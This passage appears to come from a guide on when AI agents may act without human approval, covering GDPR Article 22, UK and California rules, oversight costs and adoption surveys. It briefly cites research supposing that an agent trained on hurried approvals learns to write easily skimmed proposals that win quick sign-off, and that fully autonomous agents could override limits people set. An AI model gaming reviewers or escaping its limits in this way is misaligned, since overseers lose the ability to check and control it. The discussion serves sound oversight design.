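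The model bill would require a supermajority vote for any rule that restricts what AI may do, which the institute presents as protection against professional turf wars. The requirement could also make it hard to withdraw a permission once it has been granted. If a state allowed AI to renew prescriptions for blood thinners and then found that it was missing signs of internal bleeding, a minority of the rule-makers could block a rule ending that permission.

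## Where the law requires a person to decide

Existing laws limit what an agent may do without a person, however good its record. In California, for example, a licensed professional has to make the decision to deny medical care. In the UK, an agent may refuse a loan on its own as long as the customer can ask a person to review the result. A firm should find out the highest permission stage the law allows for each type of action before it starts counting error-free cases towards giving the agent more autonomy.

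Suppose the retailer also lets customers pay in instalments, and a second agent assesses their applications. This credit agent raises harder legal questions than the refund agent, because being refused credit can affect someone's life much more than a dispute over $45.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), has applied since 2018. Article 22 covers decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Thomas Helbing, a lawyer, writes in his commentary *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* that the purpose is to stop people becoming "the mere object of a machine decision".

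The GDPR doesn't define a decision. The UK kept the same three elements after it left the EU, and its data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains them in draft guidance. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a decision involves some evaluation of personal information, so software that only applies a simple rule doesn't make one. For example, if a business accepts only certain payment cards, the business has already made the decision and its software only applies it. A lettings platform makes a new decision each time it uses someone's rental and payment history to judge whether they may rent an expensive property.

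By this test, an agent that refunds every unopened parcel returned within 30 days is probably just applying the retailer's rule. If it uses a customer's past claims to judge whether she is lying about a cracked kettle, it is making a decision about her.

A decision is solely automated if no person has meaningful involvement in it. Someone who only enters the data or designs the system isn't meaningfully involved, because they don't consider the particular case.

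A legal effect is a change to someone's rights or legal status, such as a fine or the refusal of a benefit. The ICO gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect, while a film recommendation usually doesn't qualify. Refusing a $45 refund probably doesn't qualify either, though a lawyer could argue that consumer law entitles the customer to the money. The usual answer would be that the customer still has that right after the refusal and can enforce it.

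However, $45 may matter a great deal to a customer who needs it for food. If a firm can't reliably tell whom a decision affects significantly, the ICO advises it to apply the legal safeguards to everyone. The retailer should also treat refusing a claim and closing an account as different action types. The ICO says that freezing someone's bank account on suspicion of fraud can be a significant decision, and barring a customer from paying in instalments might also be one.

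When all three elements are present, Article 22 allows the decision only if one of these exceptions applies:

- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests.
- The person has given explicit consent.

A firm that relies on a contract or consent must let the person affected obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. To use sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, the firm needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, as well as suitable safeguards.

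The human intervention can come after the decision, so an agent at the autonomous stage can comply with Article 22. But the ICO quotes European guidance that the reviewer must have "the appropriate authority and capability to change the decision". A call-centre worker who can only read the agent's answer back to the customer doesn't meet that standard.

The contract exception is narrow because European regulators interpret "necessary" strictly. The retailer would struggle to show that it needs the agent to decide alone if its staff could assess credit applications just as effectively. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed allowing firms to use this exception even when a person could make the decision. Firms have to follow the current text unless the European Parliament and the member states' governments approve the change.

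### When a recommendation is already a decision

An agent that only makes suggestions may still fall under Article 22. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a similar question in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved.

A lender refused a loan to an applicant, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and explained its method in general terms, but kept the weights secret. Hesse's data protection commissioner declined to act, so OQ went to court in Wiesbaden, and that court referred the case to the CJEU.

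SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a score and that the lender had made the decision to refuse OQ a loan. The CJEU rejected this argument. As the National Law Review reports, calculating a score is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's account that lenders refuse applicants with low scores in almost every case.

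The court was worried about a gap in the law. If the lender alone were treated as making a decision, the customer could ask it for an explanation, but the lender wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA would know but would owe her no explanation under Article 22. Treating the score as a decision closes the gap. It also means credit agencies may produce such scores only under one of the exceptions. In its press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the court summarises this as permitting scoring "only under certain conditions".

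Lölfing and Boardman state the broader lesson in their title, *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. Suppose the credit agent recommends refusing 100 applications and staff refuse 97 of them. A court could find that the recommendations were the real decisions, even if the retailer describes this as decision support because a person enters every refusal.

The ruling doesn't settle that case. Staff would also agree 97 times if they checked every file carefully and the agent was usually right, and the CJEU set no rate of agreement above which a person counts as drawing "strongly" on a score. SCHUFA was also a separate company, whereas the retailer both runs the agent and refuses the credit, so a customer can ask it for the whole explanation. A supplier that sells credit recommendations to many shops is much closer to SCHUFA's position. For an agent the retailer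 runs itself, a court would more likely ask whether staff were meaningfully involved.

A high acceptance rate can work against the retailer. A manager may cite 97% agreement as a reason to give the agent more autonomy, while a customer's lawyer may cite it as evidence that the agent already makes the decisions. The retailer therefore needs evidence of what the staff examined as well as how often they agreed.

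### What counts as meaningful involvement?

Regulators look for a person who could realistically reach a different decision, which requires authority, competence, information and time. The table applies these four requirements to a clerk who reviews the credit agent's proposed refusals.

| Requirement | What the clerk needs |
|---|---|
| Authority | Permission to grant the application herself, without being penalised for disagreeing with the agent |
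| Competence | Training in how the agent assesses applications and where it tends to go wrong |
| Information | The application and payment history, as well as the agent's recommendation |
| Time | Long enough to weigh that information before the customer hears the result |

The ICO's draft guidance lists the first three directly. It says the reviewer should consider the relevant data each time she makes a decision. It sets no minimum time per case, but she can't do this if cases come too quickly. She also has to act before the firm applies the decision to the customer, while she can still change it.

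The ICO says that ad hoc spot checks are not enough, because they leave some decisions unchecked. Reviewing a weekly sample of refunds is useful for finding errors, but the refunds outside the sample still have no human involvement. Even for refunds in the sample, the review doesn't count as human involvement if the agent has already told the customers its answer.

Many firms misjudge whether their decisions are automated. The ICO's recruitment report, *Meaningful human involvement*, examined employers who used automated tools to score job applicants. Most thought the tools only supported their managers' decisions, but the evidence indicated that the employers were making solely automated ones. In one case study, software marked candidates green, amber or red. The manager was trained to review everyone, but he concentrated on the green candidates and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting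 them. The ICO classed those rejections as solely automated, even though he had clicked the button. The report also cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and HR staff in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

Human involvement can therefore differ between two applicants in the same queue. A person may carefully decide the successful application while the rejected one is decided automatically. This is backwards, because the rejected applicant has more reason to want a person to look.

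#### Three reviewers

A reviewer who approves 400 refusals an hour spends nine seconds on each. Even with full authority and excellent training, she can hardly open an application in that time, let alone weigh it. If she stops to read 20 of them properly, only those 20 customers get a human decision. Data Protection Report (2019), a law firm's blog, summarises earlier ICO advice that a firm may be making solely automated decisions if its reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't show that they assessed its outputs.

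Speed isn't always conclusive. A reviewer could reject 400 applications an hour if every applicant were under 18 and the law forbade lending to minors. But then a person has set a simple rule in advance, and under the ICO's guidance the software may not be making a decision.

Suppose a reviewer has ten minutes per case and the authority to disagree, but his screen shows only "Refuse: 41 out of 100". He can't tell whether the score reflects missed payments or a misspelled address, so he has no basis for changing it. The ICO expects reviewers to understand the system's logic and limitations and to take account of the data behind the decision. Its 2019 advice said that they must "weigh up" and interpret a recommendation rather than routinely apply it.

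The credit reviewer may not need to see the model's internal calculations. In one of the ICO's recruitment examples, a recruiter reads each candidate's score, answers and CV before she decides, and the ICO accepts this as meaningful involvement. Giving the credit reviewer the full application would let him form his own view in the same way. Complex profiling makes this harder, since the score may depend on patterns that he can't see in the file.

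Overturning some decisions is better evidence that a reviewer is exercising judgement, but the total can be misleading. Suppose the agent recommends granting 600 applications and refusing 400, and she overturns 30 of the 1,000 recommendations, or 3%. If all 30 were recommendations to grant, she never overturned a refusal. The refusals may all have been correct, or she may have only glanced at them, as the manager did with the red candidates. The retailer should count overrides separately for grants and refusals.

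A reviewer who never overturns anything may still be doing her job if the agent is very accurate. She can show this with a record of which documents she opened, when she opened them and why she agreed with the agent. If she also stops most of the errors planted to test her, it is hard to argue that she approves by habit.

### The UK's looser rules

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026, the date set by the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6) Regulations 2026* (2026). The new Articles 22A to 22D, in the UK version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, keep the three elements but change their legal consequences. The ICO describes this as a change from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy, 2026).

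| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A firm may not make the decision unless an exception applies | A firm may make the decision unless a restriction applies |
| Ordinary personal data | Contract necessity, authorisation by law or explicit consent | Any lawful basis except "recognised legitimate interest" |
| Sensitive data, such as health | Explicit consent, or a law serving a substantial public interest | Explicit consent, or a contract or law plus a substantial public interest |
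| Safeguards | Human intervention, a chance to comment and a right to contest | The same, plus information about the decision |

EU firms must also give people information about automated decisions, but other articles of the GDPR contain that duty.

The credit agent could therefore refuse a British customer on its own, and the retailer would not have to prove that automation was necessary. The retailer would have to tell her about the decision, let her respond and have a person reconsider it if she asked. For the agent to refuse a French customer on its own, one of the three exceptions would have to apply.

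The restriction on sensitive data may affect more decisions than a firm expects. A bank statement can show payments to a fertility clinic or donations to a church. If the agent infers a customer's health or religion from these and bases its refusal even partly on the inference, ordinary safeguards are not enough. An agent that dismisses employees for absence would have the same problem, because absence records often contain medical information.

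"Recognised legitimate interest" is a legal basis for using personal data for purposes Parliament has approved in advance, including preventing crime. A firm that relies on it doesn't have to weigh its interests against the person's, but it can't use it for a significant decision that is solely automated. A retailer whose agent bars customers for suspected fraud on its own would need a different basis, such as ordinary legitimate interests, which does require the retailer to weigh its interests against the customer's.

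The ICO told British employers to either ensure meaningful human involvement in every decision about every candidate or accept that the decisions are automated and apply the safeguards. The second route may be more honest for a firm with thousands of applications, because an applicant refused after a nine-second review may wrongly believe that a person has already considered her case. If she knows that software refused her, she can at least ask for a person to consider it.

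The details could still change, because ministers can make regulations defining what counts as meaningful human involvement and as a significant effect. The ICO's guidance on automated decisions was also still a draft when its consultation closed on 29 May 2026. The regulator became the Information Commission on 30 September, according to the government's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The Commission's report *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still described the guidance as "forthcoming".

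A statutory code will follow. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* (2026) expects it no earlier than 2027 and notes that courts will have to take it into account, which they don't have to do with ordinary guidance. The ICO also asked firms for evidence about AI agents by 20 November 2026. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) lists security, logging and who is legally responsible for the data among the request's themes.

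### The AI Act's duty of oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mainly governs how high-risk AI systems are designed, rather than requiring a person to approve what they do. The company that builds such a system must make it possible for people to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override the system and stop it. Under Article 26, the firm that uses the system must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

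The amount of oversight the Act requires depends on the system's risks, its autonomy and how the firm uses it. The Act requires a specific number of people only for systems that identify someone remotely from biometric data, such as a face. At least two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness, selecting job applicants, dismissing employees and deciding who is eligible for essential public services such as healthcare. It doesn't include ordinary refunds, so Article 14 would cover the retailer's credit agent but not its refund agent.

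The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime.

A firm that uses an agent to decide credit applications will eventually have to satisfy both Article 14 of the EU AI Act and Article 22 of the GDPR. Suppose the agent refuses applications alone while a trained supervisor watches its results and can stop it at any time. This arrangement might satisfy Article 14, but it would still breach Article 22 if none of the exceptions applied, because the supervisor doesn't review individual applications before the agent refuses them.

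### American laws that name a human decider

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22. Some states require a person to make certain decisions, and California has gone further than most.

#### Dismissal

California's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", prohibits an employer from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026. The statute's text, in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), clearly sets the effective date as 1 July 2027, although National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives 1 January 2027.

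An employer may still rely "primarily" on the system's output if a person corroborates it. The reviewer can use the data behind the output or other evidence, such as personnel files, performance reviews or witness interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use it. In the National Law Review's example, software reads an employee's timecards and flags him for chronic absence. The reviewer finds in his file that he was on legally protected leave, so the employer has to drop the finding.

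An employer that relied primarily on the system must also tell the employee so in a separate written notice, confirm that a person corroborated the result, and name someone to contact. The employee can ask for a description of the data about them that the system used.

The law has two weak points. It doesn't define "primarily", so an employer may claim that the software was only one factor among several. The reviewer may also corroborate the output with the same data that produced it. If a broken clock recorded an employee as late six times, both the software and a reviewer who checked only the clock's records would conclude that he was late.

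The rules on proof help with the first problem. Once someone shows that the employer used a system to make the decision, the employer has to prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the law. The penalty is only $500 per violation, so an employer that wrongly dismisses 40 people would owe $20,000 if each dismissal counts as one violation. A court can also award punitive damages and legal fees, though.

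California's governor had vetoed a broader bill, SB 7, in 2025. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026), SB 7 would also have covered hiring, promotions and independent contractors. The 2026 law doesn't cover hiring, so it doesn't stop an agent from rejecting job applicants on its own. A union contract can also waive the law's rules if the contract says so clearly and protects workers from algorithmic management in another way.

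#### Loans and other significant decisions

California's privacy agency finalised separate rules on automated decision-making technology in July 2025, and businesses that use the technology must comply from 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *California Governor Vetoes Bill That Would Have Required Employers To Provide Notice* (2025). The rules cover significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare.

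The rules apply to technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, a human decision. A decision falls outside them only if a person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result. These conditions closely resemble the ICO's, so a firm could design one review process for both places.

When the rules do apply, the business must give notice before it uses the technology, explain the decision on request and generally let people opt out. It doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it provides an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. An agent can therefore refuse an application on its own, as in the UK, if someone qualified will hear the appeal.

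The rules count instalment plans as a financial service, so they may apply to the retailer's credit agent. But California's privacy act exempts personal information that federal financial or health privacy laws cover, so the rules don't apply to many bank loans and hospital decisions.

#### Denial of care

California doesn't allow a health insurer's software to deny, delay or change care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. Under SB 1120, in force since January 2025, only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may make that decision. The reviewer must consider the patient's own history and circumstances.

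The limit applies to denials, not approvals. An insurer's agent could approve a knee scan alone, but if it found the scan unnecessary, it would have to pass the request to a physician. The insurer should also track how long those requests wait. If approvals take a minute and possible denials wait for weeks, a patient could argue that the software has delayed her care, which the law also forbids.

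The same approach would suit the refund agent, though no law requires it. The retailer could let the agent pay small claims on its own but have it send every proposed refusal to a clerk. Customers who stand to lose money would then have a person review their claims, while most claims would still be paid immediately.

#### Work reserved for licensed professionals

Licensing laws also require a person to decide, even though they don't mention AI. If only a licensed professional may prescribe a drug, an agent can prepare the prescription but can't authorise it. Utah had to suspend its own rules before Doctronic's system could renew prescriptions without a doctor's prior approval.

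PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that a new California law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, though AI may still advise. Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers* describes another new state law that stops lawyers from "fully handing over core legal work", such as drafting briefs, to AI. The word "fully" suggests that a lawyer may start from an agent's draft but must do real work on it before filing it.

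### The highest stage for each action

The table covers data protection law and the rules on specific decisions. In it, "approval" means a review that meets the tests of authority, competence, information and time. If the reviewer only clicks "approve", the action legally belongs to the autonomous stage, whatever the firm calls it.

Other laws may require more. A British employer must normally follow a fair procedure before it dismisses someone. That would be difficult for an agent acting alone, even with every data protection safeguard in place. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will also apply its oversight duties to loan refusals and dismissals.

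| Action type | EU | UK | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small refund | Autonomous; Article 22 will rarely apply | Autonomous; add safeguards if some refusals could be significant | Autonomous; the automated-decision rules don't list refunds |
| Loan refusal | Autonomous under one of the three exceptions, with safeguards; otherwise approval | Autonomous with the four safeguards, if the decision uses no sensitive data | Autonomous; from January 2027, notice and an opt-out or human appeal where the privacy rules apply |
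| Dismissal | Usually approval, because necessity and freely given consent are hard to show | Autonomous with safeguards under data law; usually approval if health data is involved | Approval from July 2027, with a person corroborating the system's output |
| Denial of care by a health insurer | Usually approval; autonomous only under an exception that also permits the use of health data | Usually approval; autonomous only with explicit consent, or a contract or law plus a substantial public interest | Approval, with a licensed physician or other competent professional making the decision |
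| Prescription | Approval by an authorised prescriber | Approval by an authorised prescriber | Approval by a licensed prescriber |

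## Whether an agent should move up at all

The law sets a highest stage for some actions, but it doesn't require a firm to reach it. A permission ladder can still make the autonomous stage look like the goal. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026), for example, describes four stages in a "progression toward autonomous agents" and says demonstrated reliability should drive each move. On that view, an agent that has spent two years at the approval stage is behind schedule, even though that may be the right stage for its work.

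### Reasons to climb

Reviewing 1,500 small refunds a month at $0.75 each costs the retailer $13,500 a year. A trial of 200 supervised cases costs $150 and is run once for each version of the agent.

Delay can also harm customers. Someone who forgets her password on Saturday night and needs a clerk's approval for a reset may be unable to order anything until Monday. But a lot of work can wait a little. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked teams with deployed agents how long a response may take, and 66% allowed minutes or longer. Fifteen of the 20 deployments they studied in depth could run in the background, some in hourly or overnight batches. Such firms would lose little by waiting up to an hour for approval.

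Tired reviewers may add too little safety to justify their cost. Suppose the agent gets 40 of 1,000 small refunds wrong, and clerks catch only 13.6% of the errors, as testers did in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands. The clerks' time costs $750, but they stop only five or six errors, worth at most $300. Still, the agent's 4% error rate is well above the break-even rate of 1.5%, so the retailer shouldn't let it act alone. Clerks who caught 80% of the errors would prevent losses of up to $1,600, so it makes sense to try to improve the review first.

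Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) argues against rules that make people approve every action, which "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate of its coding agent on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. These figures don't show that intervening less improved the results, since a better agent would also need less help. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test the output. Refund decisions are harder to supervise because a clerk can't run a test to find out whether the customer told the truth.

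### Reasons to stop

Firms can learn from a wrong $10 refund, but some errors are too harmful to learn from by trial. If an agent renews a blood thinner for the wrong patient, she may bleed to death before the error appears in the agent's record. A good record is also only part of the case for moving an agent up. *AI-GRACE* requires technical evidence that the agent can do the work, permission under law, contract and company policy, and a decision by an accountable person to accept the remaining risk. None of these establishes the others. If no acceptable set of limits exists, the firm shouldn't deploy the agent for that work.

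People may also lose the skill to take the work back, which would make it hard to demote the agent. In their 2026 paper on oversight, Mitchell and colleagues add that the damage could spread to the agent. If its developers train it on approvals from tired clerks, it may learn to write confident, easily skimmed proposals that get a quick yes. They present this loop as a possibility and did not measure it.

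One objection to the paper's argument about lost skill is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. The paper argues that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent asks the person to authorise actions in a plan already under way. The difference is real, but much of the paper's evidence on lost skill comes from chatbots and users' own reports. The argument applies to the approval stage as well, because people also lose skill when they approve proposals all day. It makes a stronger case for regular practice without the agent than for stopping at any particular stage.

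Responsibility can become unclear as well. *Separating Capability from Permission* says that an agent should have no more autonomy than the firm is prepared to be accountable for, however capable the agent is. Keeping a person in the process doesn't settle who is accountable, because a clerk who approves 130 refunds a day barely has time to read the decisions she puts her name on. At the autonomous stage, there may be no clerk's name on the decision. If no manager will answer for the agent's mistakes with a given action type, the retailer has a good reason not to promote the agent for that type.

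### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, led an earlier paper with a more general objection. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond predefined constraints. Their argument has four main premises:

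1. Autonomy comes in degrees. At the lowest of five levels, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the highest, the model creates and runs new code.
2. The more control people give up, the more risks arise. The paper examines 14 values and finds that risks to privacy, safety and security, among others, grow with autonomy.
3. An agent free to write and run any code could override the limits that people set.
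4. Full autonomy has no clear benefit to set against these harms, while agents under some human control offer a better balance.

The paper recalls a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. The example supports human control, but those people needed independent information to catch the error, and a clerk who sees only the agent's proposal has none.

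Supporters of full autonomy hope that it will help explain human intelligence, offset human error, or lead to a general AI that could tackle problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues, who cite these hopes, answer that people should keep some control even over a general AI. This is a reasonable answer to the hope for a general AI, since a system could help with hunger without being free to override its operators.

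The second premise is more open to challenge. The paper bases it on earlier research, product descriptions and news reports, and does not measure how often harm occurs at each level. It makes a good case that risk rises with autonomy, but not that each increase in risk outweighs the benefit. Feng and colleagues, who cite the paper, agree that autonomy can amplify harm. However, a firm can contain some of the damage with a closed environment or a cap. The paper reported in early 2025 that technology companies had held back from agents that buy things on their own, but standards such as AP2 now exist to limit what such agents may spend.

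#### Does a narrow agent count?

In the paper's sense, the refund agent at the autonomous stage is a multi-step agent, one level below full autonomy, because the retailer decides which functions exist and the agent decides which to use, when and how. It also falls short of full autonomy under other definitions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, reproduced in *Defining AI Agents*, defines full autonomy as performing all tasks without oversight and gives an agent limited to a single automated task only "restricted autonomy". *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) reserves the term "fully autonomous" for AI that can develop its own objectives, and the refund agent can't choose to pursue anything other than refunds.

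Coding agents are harder to place because the 2025 paper describes its top level in two ways. Its table of levels requires only that the model "creates & executes new code", which an ordinary coding agent does even if a person approves every command. The text adds "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude an agent confined to a test environment. The second description fits the argument better, since the danger lies in escaping the limits people set.

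The objection can still apply to a collection of narrow permissions. Suppose the retailer separately lets its agent reset passwords, change email addresses and send replacement goods. A fraudster could persuade it to change the email address on someone's account, reset the password and send a replacement to a new location, even though each action may have an excellent record by itself. Mitchell and colleagues warn that operations which seem safe individually can combine harmfully, and *AI-GRACE* accordingly requires a firm to assess the sequence of actions and the total exposure. The retailer would need to test the new combination each time it promotes the agent, or block replacements for a few days after a change of email address.

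### A ladder or a fixed assignment by risk?

A firm could do without promotions by letting low-risk actions start at the autonomous stage and keeping high-risk ones under human control permanently. *When Does AI Augment Work?* (2026) gives criteria for this kind of split. Agents should get work where actions are reversible and people can still inspect the errors, while people keep decisions about goals, interpretation and consequential use. In its example of a social survey, an agent interviews people within approved bounds, and researchers decide what the survey is for and how to interpret it. Under these criteria, researchers would keep those decisions however well the agent conducted the interviews.

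The table applies both approaches to three actions, with assumed losses. The last column uses the cost-based threshold, which is three times the loss from an error divided by the cost of a review.

| Action | Loss from one error | Cost of one review | Fixed assignment | Clean cases a ladder requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password reset, with the link sent only to the registered address | $1 | $0.75 | Autonomous from the first day | Fewer than 5 |
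| $10 refund | $10 | $0.75 | Autonomous from the first day | 40 |
| Amendment to a supplier's contract | $50,000 | $100 | Never autonomous | 1,500 |

For the password reset, the two approaches barely differ. The worst likely error is an unwanted email, so a trial would reveal almost nothing. But if the tool lets the agent send the link to a new address when it believes the customer's story, a mistake could give the account to the wrong person. At an assumed loss of $500, the ladder would require 2,000 clean cases, and a fixed assignment should put this version in a different risk class. A firm that classifies actions by name alone could easily put both versions in the same class.

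The ladder does better on the $10 refund, where forty reviews cost $30. Suppose the retailer skips them and the agent, having misread the policy, gets half its refunds wrong. At 50 refunds a day, the retailer would lose $250 on the first day. A sample that evening might reveal the fault, but a clerk checking proposals would probably have noticed it after a few cases. Low risk per action therefore justifies shortening the trial but not skipping it.

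The fixed assignment is better for the contract amendment. If the retailer makes 20 amendments a year, collecting 1,500 clean cases would take 75 years. The retailer may not know which cases are clean, because a badly worded liability clause can go unnoticed until a dispute years later. The ladder would also keep the agent from acting alone, but after 60 successful amendments a manager could argue that promotion must be close. A permanent ban avoids that argument. It should apply only to amendments with real consequences, though, since changing a supplier's telephone number in an appendix doesn't require a lawyer.

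The two approaches differ most on medium-risk actions, such as a $200 refund. Ladders are most useful here because the risk is too high to trust an untested agent but low enough for evidence to change the decision. Permanently barring a good agent from these actions would waste clerks' time, and giving a bad one immediate freedom would put the retailer at risk.

### Where firms actually stand

More large firms are expanding their use of agents. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, conducted from 4 May to 8 June. Of the respondents at organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, the respondents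 came from 97 countries. Scaling was most common in IT, at 12% of all respondents, and least common in manufacturing, at 3%.

These figures measure how widely firms use agents, not how freely the agents act. A firm may run an agent in every department and still have a person approve each action. The 6% of respondents who reported the largest financial gains from AI were more likely than the rest to be scaling agents, and also more likely to have set rules for when a person must check the output. The survey can't show whether those rules contributed to the gains, but human checks evidently don't prevent wide use.

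Other sources come closer to measuring permission, and the table separates what people say from what logs show.

| Source | Kind of evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Answers from 60 teams with agents in production or pilots | 68% of agents run at most ten steps before a person intervenes; 47% run fewer than five |
| Choudhuri and colleagues | Preferences of 448 Microsoft developers | 74% of responses accept no more than action with approval; 10% accept action with an optional veto; 16% accept full automation |
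| Anthropic | Log of 998,481 tool calls | 73% appear to involve a person in some way; 0.8% appear irreversible |

Pan and colleagues collected their data from April to November 2025, mostly through professional networks and events for people who build agents, so they don't offer their percentages as fixed estimates for all firms. In 16 of the 20 deployments covered by their interviews, agents followed workflows that people had laid out in advance. Only one let an agent explore freely, in an isolated environment with strict tests before any change went live. Teams gave up some capability to keep control, and Pan and colleagues suggest that human involvement may last as a deliberate design choice. The number of steps is an imperfect measure of permission, because an agent that stops after eight steps may already have sent a payment at the third.

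Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, asked developers where they did and didn't want AI to play a role, and classified 1,535 answers. Developers accepted more autonomy for testing and security checks, and less for design, mentoring and communication. They also gave up less control over tasks they identified with and enjoyed, so their preferences aren't based on risk alone. Those who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work, even if they welcomed its suggestions.

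Staff don't always know what their agents may do. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a case study of eleven teams in one software organisation, asked ten people how much control a person had over the agent's actions. One said the agent acted unsupervised, three said it needed approval, two said it couldn't act, and four were unsure. The sample is tiny, but a survey that asks such people for their firm's policy will partly record guesses. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) cites a survey by Dynatrace, a monitoring software vendor, in which people verified 69% of agents' decisions. That figure deserves little weight without details of who answered and how they counted a decision.

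The logs don't rely on people's memory, but they have other problems. Anthropic used its own model to classify each call, and the model sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none, so the company treats 73% as an upper bound on the share with human involvement. But a customer's staff may review the work later, which the logs wouldn't show. A single call may also only read a file, so the other 27% aren't all decisions that anyone would want to approve. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering.

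The logs also show that people were less involved in harder work. A person was involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. A firm that granted autonomy only for easy work would see the opposite pattern. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when a task has many steps, and that experienced users, who grant more freedom, may bring the harder tasks.

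Neither surveys nor model providers' usage data cover the whole field. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 publicly available tools for agents, notes that surveys can lag months or a year behind new uses and that model providers probably don't monitor the uses with the highest stakes. Its own method detects new tools early but misses private ones. Product documentation shows what suppliers make possible, but not how often customers use it. For example, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of its 30 agents.

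### Has anyone compared slow and fast starts?

No published study seems to compare giving agents autonomy in stages with giving it all at once. The belief that firms lose less by widening permissions slowly therefore depends on reasoning and on experience in other fields, such as medicine. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) comes closest, comparing an agent that needs approval for every message, one that sends everything itself, and one that asks only when it detects potentially sensitive information. But each agent's level of autonomy is fixed, and the study concerns people's trust and privacy worries rather than the cost of errors.

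The retailer could run a small comparison itself by randomly dividing its products into two groups. The agent would pay $10 refunds alone from the first day in one group, but only after 40 clean cases in the other. Both groups would have the same caps and daily sample. After three months, the retailer would compare total wrong refunds and review time between the groups. It would have to correct faults separately in each group, because otherwise a fix prompted by the clerks' early reviews would also protect the group that had skipped them.
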